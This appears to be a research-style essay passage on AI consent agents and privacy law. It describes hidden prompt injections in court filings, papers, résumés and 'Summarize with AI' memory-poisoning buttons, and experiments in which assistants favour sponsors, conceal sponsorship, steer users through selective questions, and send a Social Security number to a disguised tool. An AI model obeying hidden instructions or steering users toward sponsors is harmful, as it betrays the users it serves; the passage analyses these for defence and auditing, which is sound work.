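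The instructions might not have worked even if the court had used AI. *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, an article in the Russian-language outlet The Insider, reports that a 404 Media journalist gave the filing to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they gave it reason to doubt his good faith. This was one informal test of a crude instruction, and a model's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable. But it suggests that copying the method is risky for vendors, because an agent that detects the text could treat it as grounds for refusing consent.

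Elliott told Koebler that he was auditing the court to see whether it used AI. Some scientists gave a similar excuse in 2025, after journalists found that research papers contained hidden text meant to make AI reviewers praise them. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* summarises the reply of Zhicheng Lin, who analysed 18 of these papers. Lin argued that a trap for careless reviewers would tell the AI to refuse the review, whereas these instructions consistently served the authors. The same test works for a consent page, because a vendor that only wanted to detect agents could ask them to identify themselves without telling them to accept.

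In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court found that two attorneys had hidden an instruction in a petition, telling AI to treat the filing leniently. The court's software flagged the text before its language model processed the document. The court fined the attorneys about US$16,000, according to Mondaq, and referred them to the bar. Smith points out that the most likely victim of such text is the opposing lawyer, who may use an AI tool to summarise the document. Someone who uses software to get through a company's long privacy policy is in the same position.

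Job applicants hide instructions as well, though seldom. Search Engine Journal cites a study of 196,682 résumés that found them in roughly 1%.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using a related trick on people's AI assistants by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt that the company wrote. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools make them easy to create.

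These companies wanted recommendations, and Microsoft doesn't describe any effect on privacy choices. But the method could threaten a consent agent that shares its memory with a general assistant. A note that a company is trustworthy could be saved in the user profile, where it would influence every later decision about that company. The company's privacy policy could then contain no hidden instructions, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

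None of these researchers, journalists and lawyers reports a vendor hiding instructions for agents in a real privacy policy, but none of them describes searching real policies either, so this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Instructions hidden in white text would be fairly easy to find by comparing the words in a page's code with those on the screen. A visible clause that directs agents to a harmful page would be harder to find, because automated searches would also turn up thousands of genuine opt-out instructions.

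## Privacy tools and AI assistants paid by the companies they judge

A vendor that can't influence a consent agent through wording, layout or hidden text may be able to influence the company that provides the agent. The vendor can pay that company, buy it, or own the platform the agent runs on. Someone inspecting the vendor's policy and banner would then find nothing wrong, because the bias is in the agent.

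### Five routes to capture

Vendor capture can come about in at least five ways, which affect different parts of the agent.

| Route | What can change in the agent | Could the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor pays for favourable treatment | An exceptions list lets the vendor through, or the provider lowers its risk score | Yes, if the provider publishes the list; a lowered score is almost invisible |
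| The provider sells user data | Perhaps nothing in its decisions, but the agent also records what the user does | Not from the decisions; network traffic may show data leaving, but not who buys it |
| A vendor or data company buys the agent | The new owner can change anything in the next update | The sale may make the news, but a changed rule probably won't |
| The agent depends on a vendor's platform | The provider drops options that the platform forbids | A missing option is visible, but the reason for it often isn't |
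| The provider chooses self-serving defaults | The thresholds and user profile favour vendors until someone changes them | Yes, by opening the settings, which few people do |

A small reduction in the risk score could be valuable to a vendor. In the earlier example, with risk thresholds of 3 and 7, suppose the provider subtracts two points for vendors that pay it. A request that should score 8 then goes to the user as a question instead of being refused, and a request that should score 4 goes through without a question.

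Platform dependence is hard to judge because the platform's owner usually has another explanation for changes that weaken privacy tools. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, changed the rules for Chrome extensions, and the full version of the ad blocker uBlock Origin stopped working in Chrome. Google cited security and performance. Those reasons may be genuine, but the change still left Chrome users with a less capable blocker.

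Proving capture requires showing that a provider acted on a conflict of interest at users' expense. The makers of Adblock Plus, TRUSTe's seals and Avast's antivirus software all had such a conflict, but the evidence about their conduct differs a lot.

### Adblock Plus and its paid exceptions

Adblock Plus, a browser extension that blocks advertising, has let some ads through by default since 2011 under a programme called Acceptable Ads. The ads must meet criteria on placement, size and labelling, and Eyeo, the German company behind the extension, puts those that qualify on a public exceptions list. Most participants pay nothing, but those that gain more than ten million extra ad views a month pay a fee, which Eyeo has put at 30% of the additional revenue.

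Eyeo defends the programme as a compromise that funds websites. Many sites depend on advertising, and a blocker that removes every ad takes away that income while its users keep reading the sites. If modest ads get through, publishers have a reason to drop the pop-ups that drove people to install blockers. Users who want no ads can switch the exceptions off.

But Eyeo collects these fees only on ads it lets through, so stricter criteria or a default of "off" would cost it money. The criteria also mainly concern how annoying an ad is. An unobtrusive ad can still track the person who sees it, and users who want to allow only ads without third-party tracking have to choose a separate setting.

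The publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo, and in 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Eyeo's business model was lawful, overturning a lower court that had objected to the paid exceptions. The case was about unfair competition between companies, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the default is good for users. Eyeo runs the Acceptable Ads programme openly, so its conflict of interest is disclosed, and deception hasn't been proven.

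A consent agent could adopt the same model by accepting cookies by default from analytics companies that meet a published standard and pay its provider a fee. Users would find this harder to judge than Acceptable Ads, because they can see the ads that get through but not the cookies.

### TRUSTe and the reviews it skipped

TRUSTe earned money from the companies it certified, and their sites had faulty P3P codes as often as other sites did. A certifier paid this way loses customers if it is strict, because a site that expects to fail can go without a seal or buy one elsewhere. People who rely on the seal pay nothing, so they don't have this influence over the certifier.

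In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013, TRUSTe failed to carry out the annual recertification promised on its website in more than 1,000 cases. TRUSTe had also given its clients a description of itself as a non-profit to use in their privacy policies, and the FTC alleged that it did not make them stop using it after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008. The FTC argued that by recertifying sites that still used the description, TRUSTe gave them the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people.

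TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. The order prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or corporate status, and each violation could cost up to $16,000.

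When the FTC announced the case, it did not allege that TRUSTe had passed bad sites because they paid, or that the sites it skipped would have failed a review. A company might skip reviews simply to save money, but TRUSTe's customers had little reason to complain about that because they kept their seals either way. The evidence supports the claims that TRUSTe broke its promises and had a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the conflict led TRUSTe to break its promises.

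A consent agent could have this problem even if its own provider took no money from vendors. If the agent lowers the risk score of any vendor with a privacy seal, its decisions depend partly on the judgment of a company that sells those seals to vendors.

### Avast and the sale of browsing data

The antivirus company Avast told users that its software would protect their privacy by blocking third-party tracking. In 2024, the FTC alleged that Avast had collected people's browsing information through its browser extensions and antivirus software, stored it indefinitely, and sold it without adequate notice or consent. According to the FTC, Avast sold the data to more than 100 third parties through its subsidiary, Jumpshot.

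One buyer was the advertising group Omnicom. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a 2017 contract that required Jumpshot to supply, for about $2 million a year, every web address that particular consumers clicked on. The contract allowed Omnicom to combine this data with data brokers' records on individual users.

Avast at one point promised in its privacy policy that any browsing information it shared would be anonymised and in aggregate form. The FTC alleged that this was untrue, and that some of Jumpshot's agreements showed that its clients intended to link the data to individuals. A consent agent that read Avast's policy would probably have rated the sharing as low risk.

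Avast settled for $16.5 million. Among other terms, the FTC required it to delete the browsing data it had transferred to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from that data, and to notify the people affected. Because Avast settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

Avast's software could do all this while handling other companies' trackers correctly. A privacy tool can get a perfect score on a test of how well it blocks other companies' cookies and still record every page the user visits for the company that owns it.

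In 2022, Avast also bought I Don't Care About Cookies, a popular browser extension that removes cookie banners. It hides most banners, but when a site needs an answer, it accepts either all cookies or only the necessary ones, whichever is easier. The purchase is evidence of a conflict of interest but not of misconduct, because the FTC's case was about sales by Jumpshot, which had closed in early 2020, and not about this extension.

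The change of ownership still left people who had chosen a small developer's tool relying on a company that had sold browsing data. Some users moved to a community copy called I Still Don't Care About Cookies. The extension's rule of accepting cookies whenever that is easier may matter most, though it worried users least. The rule already favours vendors, so a new owner wouldn't have to change anything.

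### Which AI assistants earn money from vendors

General AI assistants are starting to have the same conflict of interest. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and the pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Microsoft has added a shopping feature, Copilot Checkout, to its assistant, though this doesn't by itself show that Microsoft earns a commission.

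*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of ChatGPT which found that ads appeared below the model's response and separate from it. This design lets OpenAI earn advertising income without necessarily biasing what the model writes.

The provider may also share users' data for advertising. *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) describes an audit in which seven academics examined 30 assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. Of the 29 products to which the question applied, 14 had a documented way for users to opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising. The other 15 had no documented way to opt out, though they don't necessarily sell data.

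Even a provider that takes no money from vendors can pass on paid content. Agents often call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other services. Pouryousef and colleagues probed public MCP servers in November 2026 and found signs of advertising on only 579 of 101,363 (0.57%). But of the 6,499 ads the servers returned, just 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the ad links hid their destination.

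Many of these ads were ordinary-looking links that earned the tool's operator a commission, possibly attached to results the tool would have returned anyway. But if a consent agent used an outside tool to look up a vendor's reputation, the model might be unable to tell whether someone had paid for the answer. The researchers propose that each paid item carry a machine-readable label, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model writes. The label would depend on operators declaring their ads honestly, though auditors could check the declarations against the links.

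### What assistants do when given a sponsor

Several teams have tested assistants whose sponsor's interests conflict with the user's. Their experiments involve shopping, loans and homework help, not consent requests, so they are only indirect evidence about consent agents.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel-booking assistant. The prompt encouraged but did not require the model to favour airlines that paid the booking site a commission. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at roughly half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

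Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer.

In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Most models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. Claude Opus 4.5 never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it almost never mentioned the sponsorship. A model can therefore give fairly balanced advice without telling the user about its conflict of interest.

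The disclosure figure calls for some caution because another model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. When Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, they had three models judge the same 1,000 replies from the open models. GPT-4o found hidden sponsorship in 33% of all replies, while an open model found it in 5%. The judges agreed much more closely on whether the assistant had mentioned the sponsored flight.

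The replication still found substantial favouritism. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. The model seems to have followed the hint to favour sponsors regardless of how much they paid. If that applies to consent, a provider might be able to bias an agent with one sentence in its prompt, without building payments into the agent's score.

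Users could almost eliminate sponsored recommendations by adding a short instruction to list all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. The table may not explain the whole drop, because the instruction also told the models how to choose. An instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and not discuss sponsorship, with no table, reduced the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, respectively.

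Privacy has no single measure, like price, that a user can compare across vendors. A user could ask for a table of what each vendor collects and who receives it, but would still have to decide how much each item matters. People who delegate consent also don't write a new prompt for every banner, so the instruction would have to be built into the agent, where the provider controls it.

#### Steering through the questions

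An agent could also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks the user. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers and two products per task. One model asked the shopper a question about preferences, and a second model, which wasn't told who the sponsor was, chose a product based on the answer.

Suppose a shopper cares most about battery life, a little about comfort and hardly at all about a third feature. The sponsored headphones are more comfortable, but the rival's battery lasts much longer. If the assistant asks whether comfort matters more than the third feature but never asks about battery life, the shopper truthfully says yes, and the second model recommends the sponsored pair without anyone having lied.

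When Li explicitly told the first model to ask questions of this kind, the sponsored product won in 70% of 40 cases, up from 40% with neutral questions. The change made 12 of the simulated shoppers worse off and none better off. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product, had no effect. The test was small and artificial, and its harmful version was deliberately manipulative, so it shows that the method can work but not that companies use it.

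A consent agent captured by a company could ask whether its user minds marketing emails, get an honest "not much", and never ask about location data. The record would contain a real question and answer, and a decision consistent with both. In Li's test, a model judged 20 of the manipulated cases and rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer. It detected the problem only when asked separately whether the question had covered the important trade-off.

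#### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence about human users. In its experiment, 2,012 participants chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". The last column of the table shows the share of the books each person named as promoted that actually were, averaged across people, with those who noticed no bias counted as zero.

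| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Placed high in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed first by the chatbot, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The persuasion had a large effect, and labels made no statistically significant difference. Disclosure alone may therefore do little for people who already let an assistant judge for them. The persuasion was less effective when hidden, but still much more effective than search placement.

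The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were not necessarily worse than the others, and people in the persuasion groups kept their book instead of taking a dollar about as often as everyone else. The experiment measured whether people were steered toward sponsored books, but not whether this harmed them.

A consent agent that decides by itself doesn't need to persuade anyone, and its user sees even less than these readers did. But models may be more careful with personal data than with flight prices. None of these teams ran a direct test, in which one of the vendors asking for consent sponsors the agent.

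### Remedies for capture

The simplest remedy is for users to pay for the agent. That gives the provider a reason to keep them satisfied, but doesn't stop it from also taking money from vendors. For example, OpenAI announced that it would show ads in ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan as well as in the free version. A subscription also doesn't prevent the provider from being sold, and it excludes people who can't afford one.

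Outsiders can check a tool for favouritism when its rules are public, as they are for the Acceptable Ads exceptions list and Consent-O-Matic. A provider of a language-model agent could publish its prompt, thresholds and exceptions, which would expose a crude instruction to favour sponsors. But the prompt alone doesn't determine how the model behaves. In the flight experiment, models with the same sponsorship instructions favoured sponsors at very different rates, so someone would still have to test the agent.

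A legal duty of loyalty would require the provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own, as a trustee must. It would cover conduct that laws against deception do not. The FTC's case against TRUSTe depended on false statements, which a provider that openly favoured paying vendors would not have made. Disclosing the conflict of interest might not satisfy a duty of loyalty. Germany already requires recognised consent services to be independent.

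The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to a similar proposal for large online platforms. They argue that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from the use of personal data, and so can't also be loyal to its users. This conflict is serious for a browser maker that sells advertising, but less so for a company whose only business is selling consent agents to users, because its duties to shareholders and users mostly agree.

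An instruction in the prompt cannot replace such a duty. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time. When Maier and colleagues tried a similar instruction on GPT-4o, the rate fell from 45% to 26%.

#### Checking an agent against its own policy

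Outside audits can check an agent without relying on the provider's good intentions. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that compares what an agent does with the privacy policy it is supposed to follow. Four language models first turn the policy into a structured list of data types. For each type, the list states how the agent may collect the data, what it may use the data for, who may receive the data and how long the agent may keep it. The tool takes a vote among the models to reduce errors. While the agent works, a program on the user's device detects personal data in the agent's traffic and checks each transfer against the list. AudAgent can display a violation or block the transfer.

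In one demonstration, a user had set a rule against giving personal email addresses to outside tools. When the user asked an agent to find a friend's contact details, AudAgent flagged the agent's attempt to send a personal email address to a search service. In another demonstration, the researchers disguised a web search tool as a tool for saving files and asked four agents to give it a US Social Security number. The agent running on GPT-4o refused, the one on DeepSeek asked for confirmation, and those on Claude and Gemini went ahead. None of the four companies' policies specifically protected these numbers, so AudAgent needed a built-in rule to block the transfers.

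AudAgent could flag an agent that sent browsing history to a company not named in the agent's privacy policy, but it monitors only traffic to and from the user's device. If Avast's policy had allowed the software to send browsing data to Avast, AudAgent would have approved that transfer and missed Jumpshot's later sales. The provider also writes the policy that AudAgent enforces. The researchers acknowledge that some clauses are too vague to turn into rules, and their model classifies every purpose as either "relevant" or "irrelevant".

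AudAgent also can't detect favouritism in consent decisions, because an agent that accepts too many requests from paying vendors may still follow its own privacy policy when handling its user's data. An auditor could test for favouritism with the method of the flight experiment, by showing the agent the same privacy policy many times and changing only the vendor's name. If the agent accepted 60 of 100 requests from a paying vendor and 45 of 100 from another company, the 15-point gap would be about twice its standard error. Detecting a smaller gap would take more runs.

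Swapping vendor names would reveal whether the agent favors a particular vendor, but not whether its provider had raised the acceptance threshold for all vendors, because they would all benefit equally. To detect that, the auditor would have to compare the agent's decisions with what its users want.

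## Binding opt-out signals and independence rules for consent services

Auditing a consent agent shows bias only after the agent has made decisions for people. Lawmakers have tried to make manipulation harder in advance. California requires companies to obey automatic refusals, and Germany certifies consent services that are independent of vendors. The European Commission proposed machine-readable choices for the whole EU, but the member states have dropped them from their version of the law.

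### A refusal in every page request

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser or extension setting that lets users tell sites not to sell their personal data or share it with third parties. It adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request for a web page, and scripts on the page can also read the setting. Unlike P3P, the earlier standard, GPC carries no information written by the vendor.

The GPC signal has legal force in California because of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) explains that this law lets businesses collect data by default and leaves users to opt out, but requires covered businesses to treat GPC as a valid opt-out. The law covers companies that do business in California and meet one of three conditions: they have annual revenue of at least $25 million; they buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000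 consumers or households; or they get at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. A "sale" doesn't have to involve money. "Sharing" means passing on data for advertising based on what people do across different sites.

A shop that receives a GPC signal can therefore still record everything a visitor does on its own site and keep the records for years.

California has enforced the duty to honour opt-out signals. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case over undisclosed tracking and a failure to honour GPC. In 2025 the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million in a case about sharing health-related browsing data after people had opted out. Its cookie banner had also falsely claimed to turn tracking off. *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* (Kollnig, 2026) reports that twelve US states now require companies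 to honour GPC.

Many people use browsers with no GPC setting, so they have to install something to send the signal. California's Opt Me Out Act, passed in October 2025, requires browser makers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal from January 2027. The setting must be easy to find, but it doesn't have to be on by default. The law also protects browser makers from liability when a website ignores the signal.

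### What a signal can't decide

GPC turns the user's preference directly into a refusal, without estimating the vendor's practices. Euphemisms, buried clauses and hidden instructions can't change that refusal, because GPC doesn't read them. The browser also sends the signal with the page request, before the vendor can show anyone a prominent accept button.

A drawback of GPC is that it sends the same refusal to every site. A user may be happy for a local newspaper to share data with advertisers but want to refuse data brokers. The user could switch the signal off for the newspaper, and a browser could keep a list of such exceptions, but someone has to decide which sites belong on it. If the user gives that job to a language model that reads privacy policies, the vendor's wording can again influence the decision.

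A more detailed signal would help with some of these cases. *Hey Europe* (Searls, 2026) describes Advanced Data Protection Control, which the privacy group noyb and the Sustainable Computing Lab are developing to communicate more specific choices than GPC can. A coalition of 19 groups wants European law to make signals binding for each company and each purpose (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). A user could then allow analytics everywhere and refuse advertising, or make an exception for one publisher.

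However, like Consent-O-Matic, a signal that distinguishes between purposes relies on vendors to label their cookies honestly. Detailed signals also reveal more about the person sending them. Everyone who turns on GPC sends the same signal, but an unusual combination of 20 choices could help a site recognise a returning visitor.

Businesses can also ask the user to reconsider. If the signal conflicts with an earlier setting that let a business share the user's data, California's regulations require the business to honour the signal but allow it to point out the conflict and ask for consent. A browser agent that clicks through this request as it would any other pop-up could cancel the refusal the user's browser had just sent.

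### Do websites obey?

Dawoud and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether sites honour GPC. They took 998 websites from an earlier study and used revenue and ownership records to identify 602 as subject to the CCPA and 396 as exempt. They used GPT-4o to record what each site's privacy policy claimed, and its labels matched their own hand labels 97% of the time on a sample of 100 policies. An automated Chrome browser in California visited each homepage in mid-2025, with and without several privacy settings. The researchers used public databases to sort the cookies by function. The most relevant category here is "targeting" cookies, which serve advertising and tracking.

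| Privacy setting | Fewer targeting cookies, sites subject to the CCPA | Fewer targeting cookies, exempt sites |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track, an older signal that sites may ignore | 34% | 44% |
| GPC | 55% | 56% |
| uBlock Origin, a blocker | 83% | 93% |

GPC reduced the number of targeting cookies, but on sites that had to honour it, 45% of all targeting cookies and 59% of those set by third parties remained.

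The similar results for the two groups are surprising, because only one had a legal duty to respond. One possible reason is that both use the same advertising companies' code, and those companies respond to GPC wherever their code runs. The law could then affect exempt sites too, and comparing the groups would underestimate its effect. But the exempt sites also cut their targeting cookies by 44% in response to Do Not Track, so some of the change may have other causes. The researchers crawled the sites only once and acknowledge that cookies can vary between visits.

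They also compared each site's behaviour with its policy. Among the sites subject to the law, 163 claimed to honour GPC, and 151 of those had usable cookie data. The researchers report that 39% showed no reduction in targeting cookies when they received the signal. But that percentage covers only the 110 sites that set targeting cookies both with and without GPC, so it leaves out any site that responded by dropping them completely. Of all 151 sites, 43 (28%) showed no reduction, which is still a lot of sites whose behaviour seems to contradict their policies.

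A cookie alone doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because the CCPA regulates the sale and sharing of data, and a company could set an advertising cookie without doing either. Dawoud and colleagues present their results as leads for investigators. The results still matter for an agent that reads policies, because it might lower a vendor's risk score after finding a promise to honour GPC, and in this sample that promise was often a poor guide to which cookies the site set.

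A March 2026 audit by webXray, a Californian company, reached harsher conclusions. It examined traffic between browsers and websites and found that nearly 200 advertising services ignored opt-out signals from users in California, according to Sims in *Clicking "reject cookies" might not actually do anything*. It also found that 55% of the sites set cookies after users declined them, and 78% of consent banners did nothing to enforce the user's choice. Google's network reportedly ignored 86% of opt-out requests and Microsoft's about half, while Meta's tracking code didn't appear to check for a signal.

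All three companies disputed the findings. Microsoft replied that sites need some cookies to function. That is a reasonable objection if the 55% figure counts every kind of cookie, but it doesn't explain *PrivAudit*'s results for targeting cookies. Meta argued that some implementations let websites override opt-out signals. That may be true, but it shifts responsibility to the website without giving the user more control. Timothy Libert, the founder of webXray, is a former privacy engineer at Google, so he has relevant expertise and perhaps a grievance.

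One company can affect compliance on many sites. In June 2026, Google removed a Google Analytics feature that let website owners keep visitors' data from reaching its advertising network. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* reports that the share of US sites ignoring opt-out signals then rose from 81% to 87%, and the share of sites in Europe that kept tracking people who had rejected cookies rose from 52% to 56%. Google's separate Consent Mode, which passes on a visitor's answer to a consent banner, remained available.

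These figures appear to come from Privado, whose chief executive the article quotes right after them. Privado sells privacy compliance tools, so it benefits when companies worry about failures like these. The article doesn't describe the method or give the number of sites, and it includes no reply from Google. In a sample of 100 sites, the European increase would be four sites, which could easily be chance. Google's change could plausibly have caused the increase, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes made at the same time.

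The three audits measured different things, so their percentages aren't comparable, but each found widespread failures to honour refusals. uBlock Origin removed far more targeting cookies than GPC did, probably because a blocker works without the vendor's cooperation. But only a legal duty can stop a company from selling data it already holds.

### Germany's rule on who may run the agent

Germany regulates the consent service instead of the website. Section 26 of the TDDDG, its law on data protection in telecommunications and digital services, lets services that manage consent for users apply for official recognition. A service qualifies only if it has no economic interest in users giving consent or in the data it manages, and is independent of companies that may have such an interest. It must also submit a security plan and use the data only for managing consent. An ordinance that took effect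 in April 2025 sets out the details and puts the federal data protection commissioner in charge of recognition. In October 2025 the commissioner recognised the first service, a browser extension called Consenter.

The independence rule would exclude providers that charge vendors for exceptions, sell browsing histories or sell advertising themselves. But a recognised extension would still depend on the maker of the browser it runs in.

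Funding is another difficulty. A recognised service that charged websites a flat fee would earn nothing extra from each acceptance, but it might still hesitate to annoy the companies that pay it. TRUSTe had a similar problem with the sites it certified. Charging users instead would avoid this conflict, but few are likely to pay for help with cookie banners.

The scheme's biggest weakness is that websites don't have to take part. A recognised service stores a user's answer to a site and can pass it on at later visits, but only if the site has chosen to work with the service. A vendor that gets most of its consent through a misleading banner has little reason to replace it. The sites most likely to join are those that already treat refusals fairly, so the scheme may help users least on sites with misleading banners.

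Independence also doesn't make an agent reliable, since a service with no conflict of interest could still misread a vague clause or obey an instruction hidden in a policy. The German rule and GPC complement each other because the rule addresses vendor capture and GPC addresses manipulation through text and page design.

### The European signal that the Council dropped

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Article 88b would have required websites to recognise consent choices that users' software sent in machine-readable form. Makers of large browsers would have had to provide a way to send them. The proposal exempted media services, so a news site could have kept its consent banner.

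Such a signal would work differently in Europe than in California. EU law already forbids most tracking without consent, so a user who sends nothing has legally refused. A signal would mainly help by stopping websites from asking. Automating a "yes" is harder, because consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed, and a general setting chosen months earlier may be neither.

The proposal met opposition in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, by the consent software vendor iubenda, says that on 8 June 2026 ambassadors failed to agree, and that a compromise text of 10 June had already deleted the proposed article. Most accounts date the removal to the next text, published on 18 June. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google played a central part in the lobbying before the removal. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner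 retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) also singles out Germany, and Kollnig mentions reports that France and Poland favoured deletion too.

The official reasons were about evidence and feasibility. In a note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency of the Council of the EU wrote that the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, which concerned many delegations, particularly when they discussed the rules on cookies and the definition of personal data. The presidency also argued that a simplification package shouldn't reopen core principles of the GDPR. Searls adds that the presidency cited technical challenges.

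The concern about the missing assessment is fair, because a binding signal could affect the income of thousands of websites. The technical objection looks weaker. Kollnig points out that hundreds of thousands of websites already support GPC. He also reports that most participants at a workshop he helped organise in Brussels in May agreed in private that the technology isn't difficult, though readers can't check this.

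The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, confirms that the position removes the browser-based choice entirely. The Council instead aims to reduce the number of banners by widening the exemptions from consent. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* gives the examples of cookies that a site needs to provide a service, measure its audience or keep a device secure.

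Two smaller rules in the Council's text could help consent agents. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*, users must be able to refuse with one click or something equally simple, and a site must then wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose (the Commission had proposed six). The first rule would ban banners without a decline button, the design that worked best against agents in the experiment by Saito and colleagues. The second would help less if an agent starts every task in a fresh browser, because the site might have no record of the earlier refusal.

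Parliament could still bring the signal back, since it decides on an equal footing with the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once Parliament has a position. Parliament was still discussing the package in November, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, so a binding European signal is very unlikely to become law before 2027.

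| | California | Germany | Commission's proposal for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Businesses covered by the CCPA; browser makers from January 2027 | Services that seek recognition | Websites other than media services; makers of large browsers |
| Must websites obey the user's software? | Yes, for sale and sharing | No, taking part is voluntary | Yes |
| Must the software's provider be independent? | No | Yes | No |
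| Position in late 2026 | In force, with the browser duty to follow | In force, first service recognised in 2025 | Dropped by the Council; Parliament undecided |

### Publishers' income and browser makers' power

Publishers fear that fewer people will agree to tracking if refusing becomes easy. In *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal That Threatens Funding* (2026), the European Publishers Council, a trade group, argues that restricting advertising income doesn't make journalism cheaper to produce, and predicts more paywalls and less reporting. The group thinks even the EU Council's October text goes too far, and expects the exception for contextual advertising (ads chosen to match the page instead of the reader) to benefit mainly large platforms. The media exemption in the Commission's proposal would have addressed part of this complaint, but a news site's income can also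 depend on advertising companies that aren't exempt.

Kollnig replies that online advertising didn't collapse in the United States after sites adopted GPC, and that there is hardly any evidence that revenue would fall significantly. He argues that advertisers would still want to reach readers, and that phasing in the rules would soften any short-term loss.

The American experience is less reassuring than it sounds, since advertising income could have survived partly because GPC wasn't fully working. Until 2027, most people have to seek out a browser or extension that sends the signal, so advertisers may have lost little data so far. If the audits are right, many companies also kept tracking people who did send it. A binding European signal that most people used and companies obeyed would be a much bigger change.

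Kill the Cookie Banner, a campaign by European civil society groups that supports the signal, claims that banners get up to 90% of people to say yes although only around 3% want to be tracked. If that is even roughly true, an accurate signal would remove most of the consent that tracking-based advertising relies on. Publishers wouldn't lose the same share of their income, because they could still sell contextual ads, but the loss might be serious for some. The figures also weaken the publishers' case, because they imply that much of this income comes from permission people never meant to give. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, accuses the tracking industry of wanting to keep the banner so that it can manipulate users' choices.

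The European Publishers Council welcomed the removal of the browser setting because the setting would have given browser companies more control over publishers' relationships with their readers. This objection is serious because Google makes Chrome and also sells advertising. It could design the settings screen in a way that hurts rival advertising networks while still collecting data from people signed in to their Google accounts.

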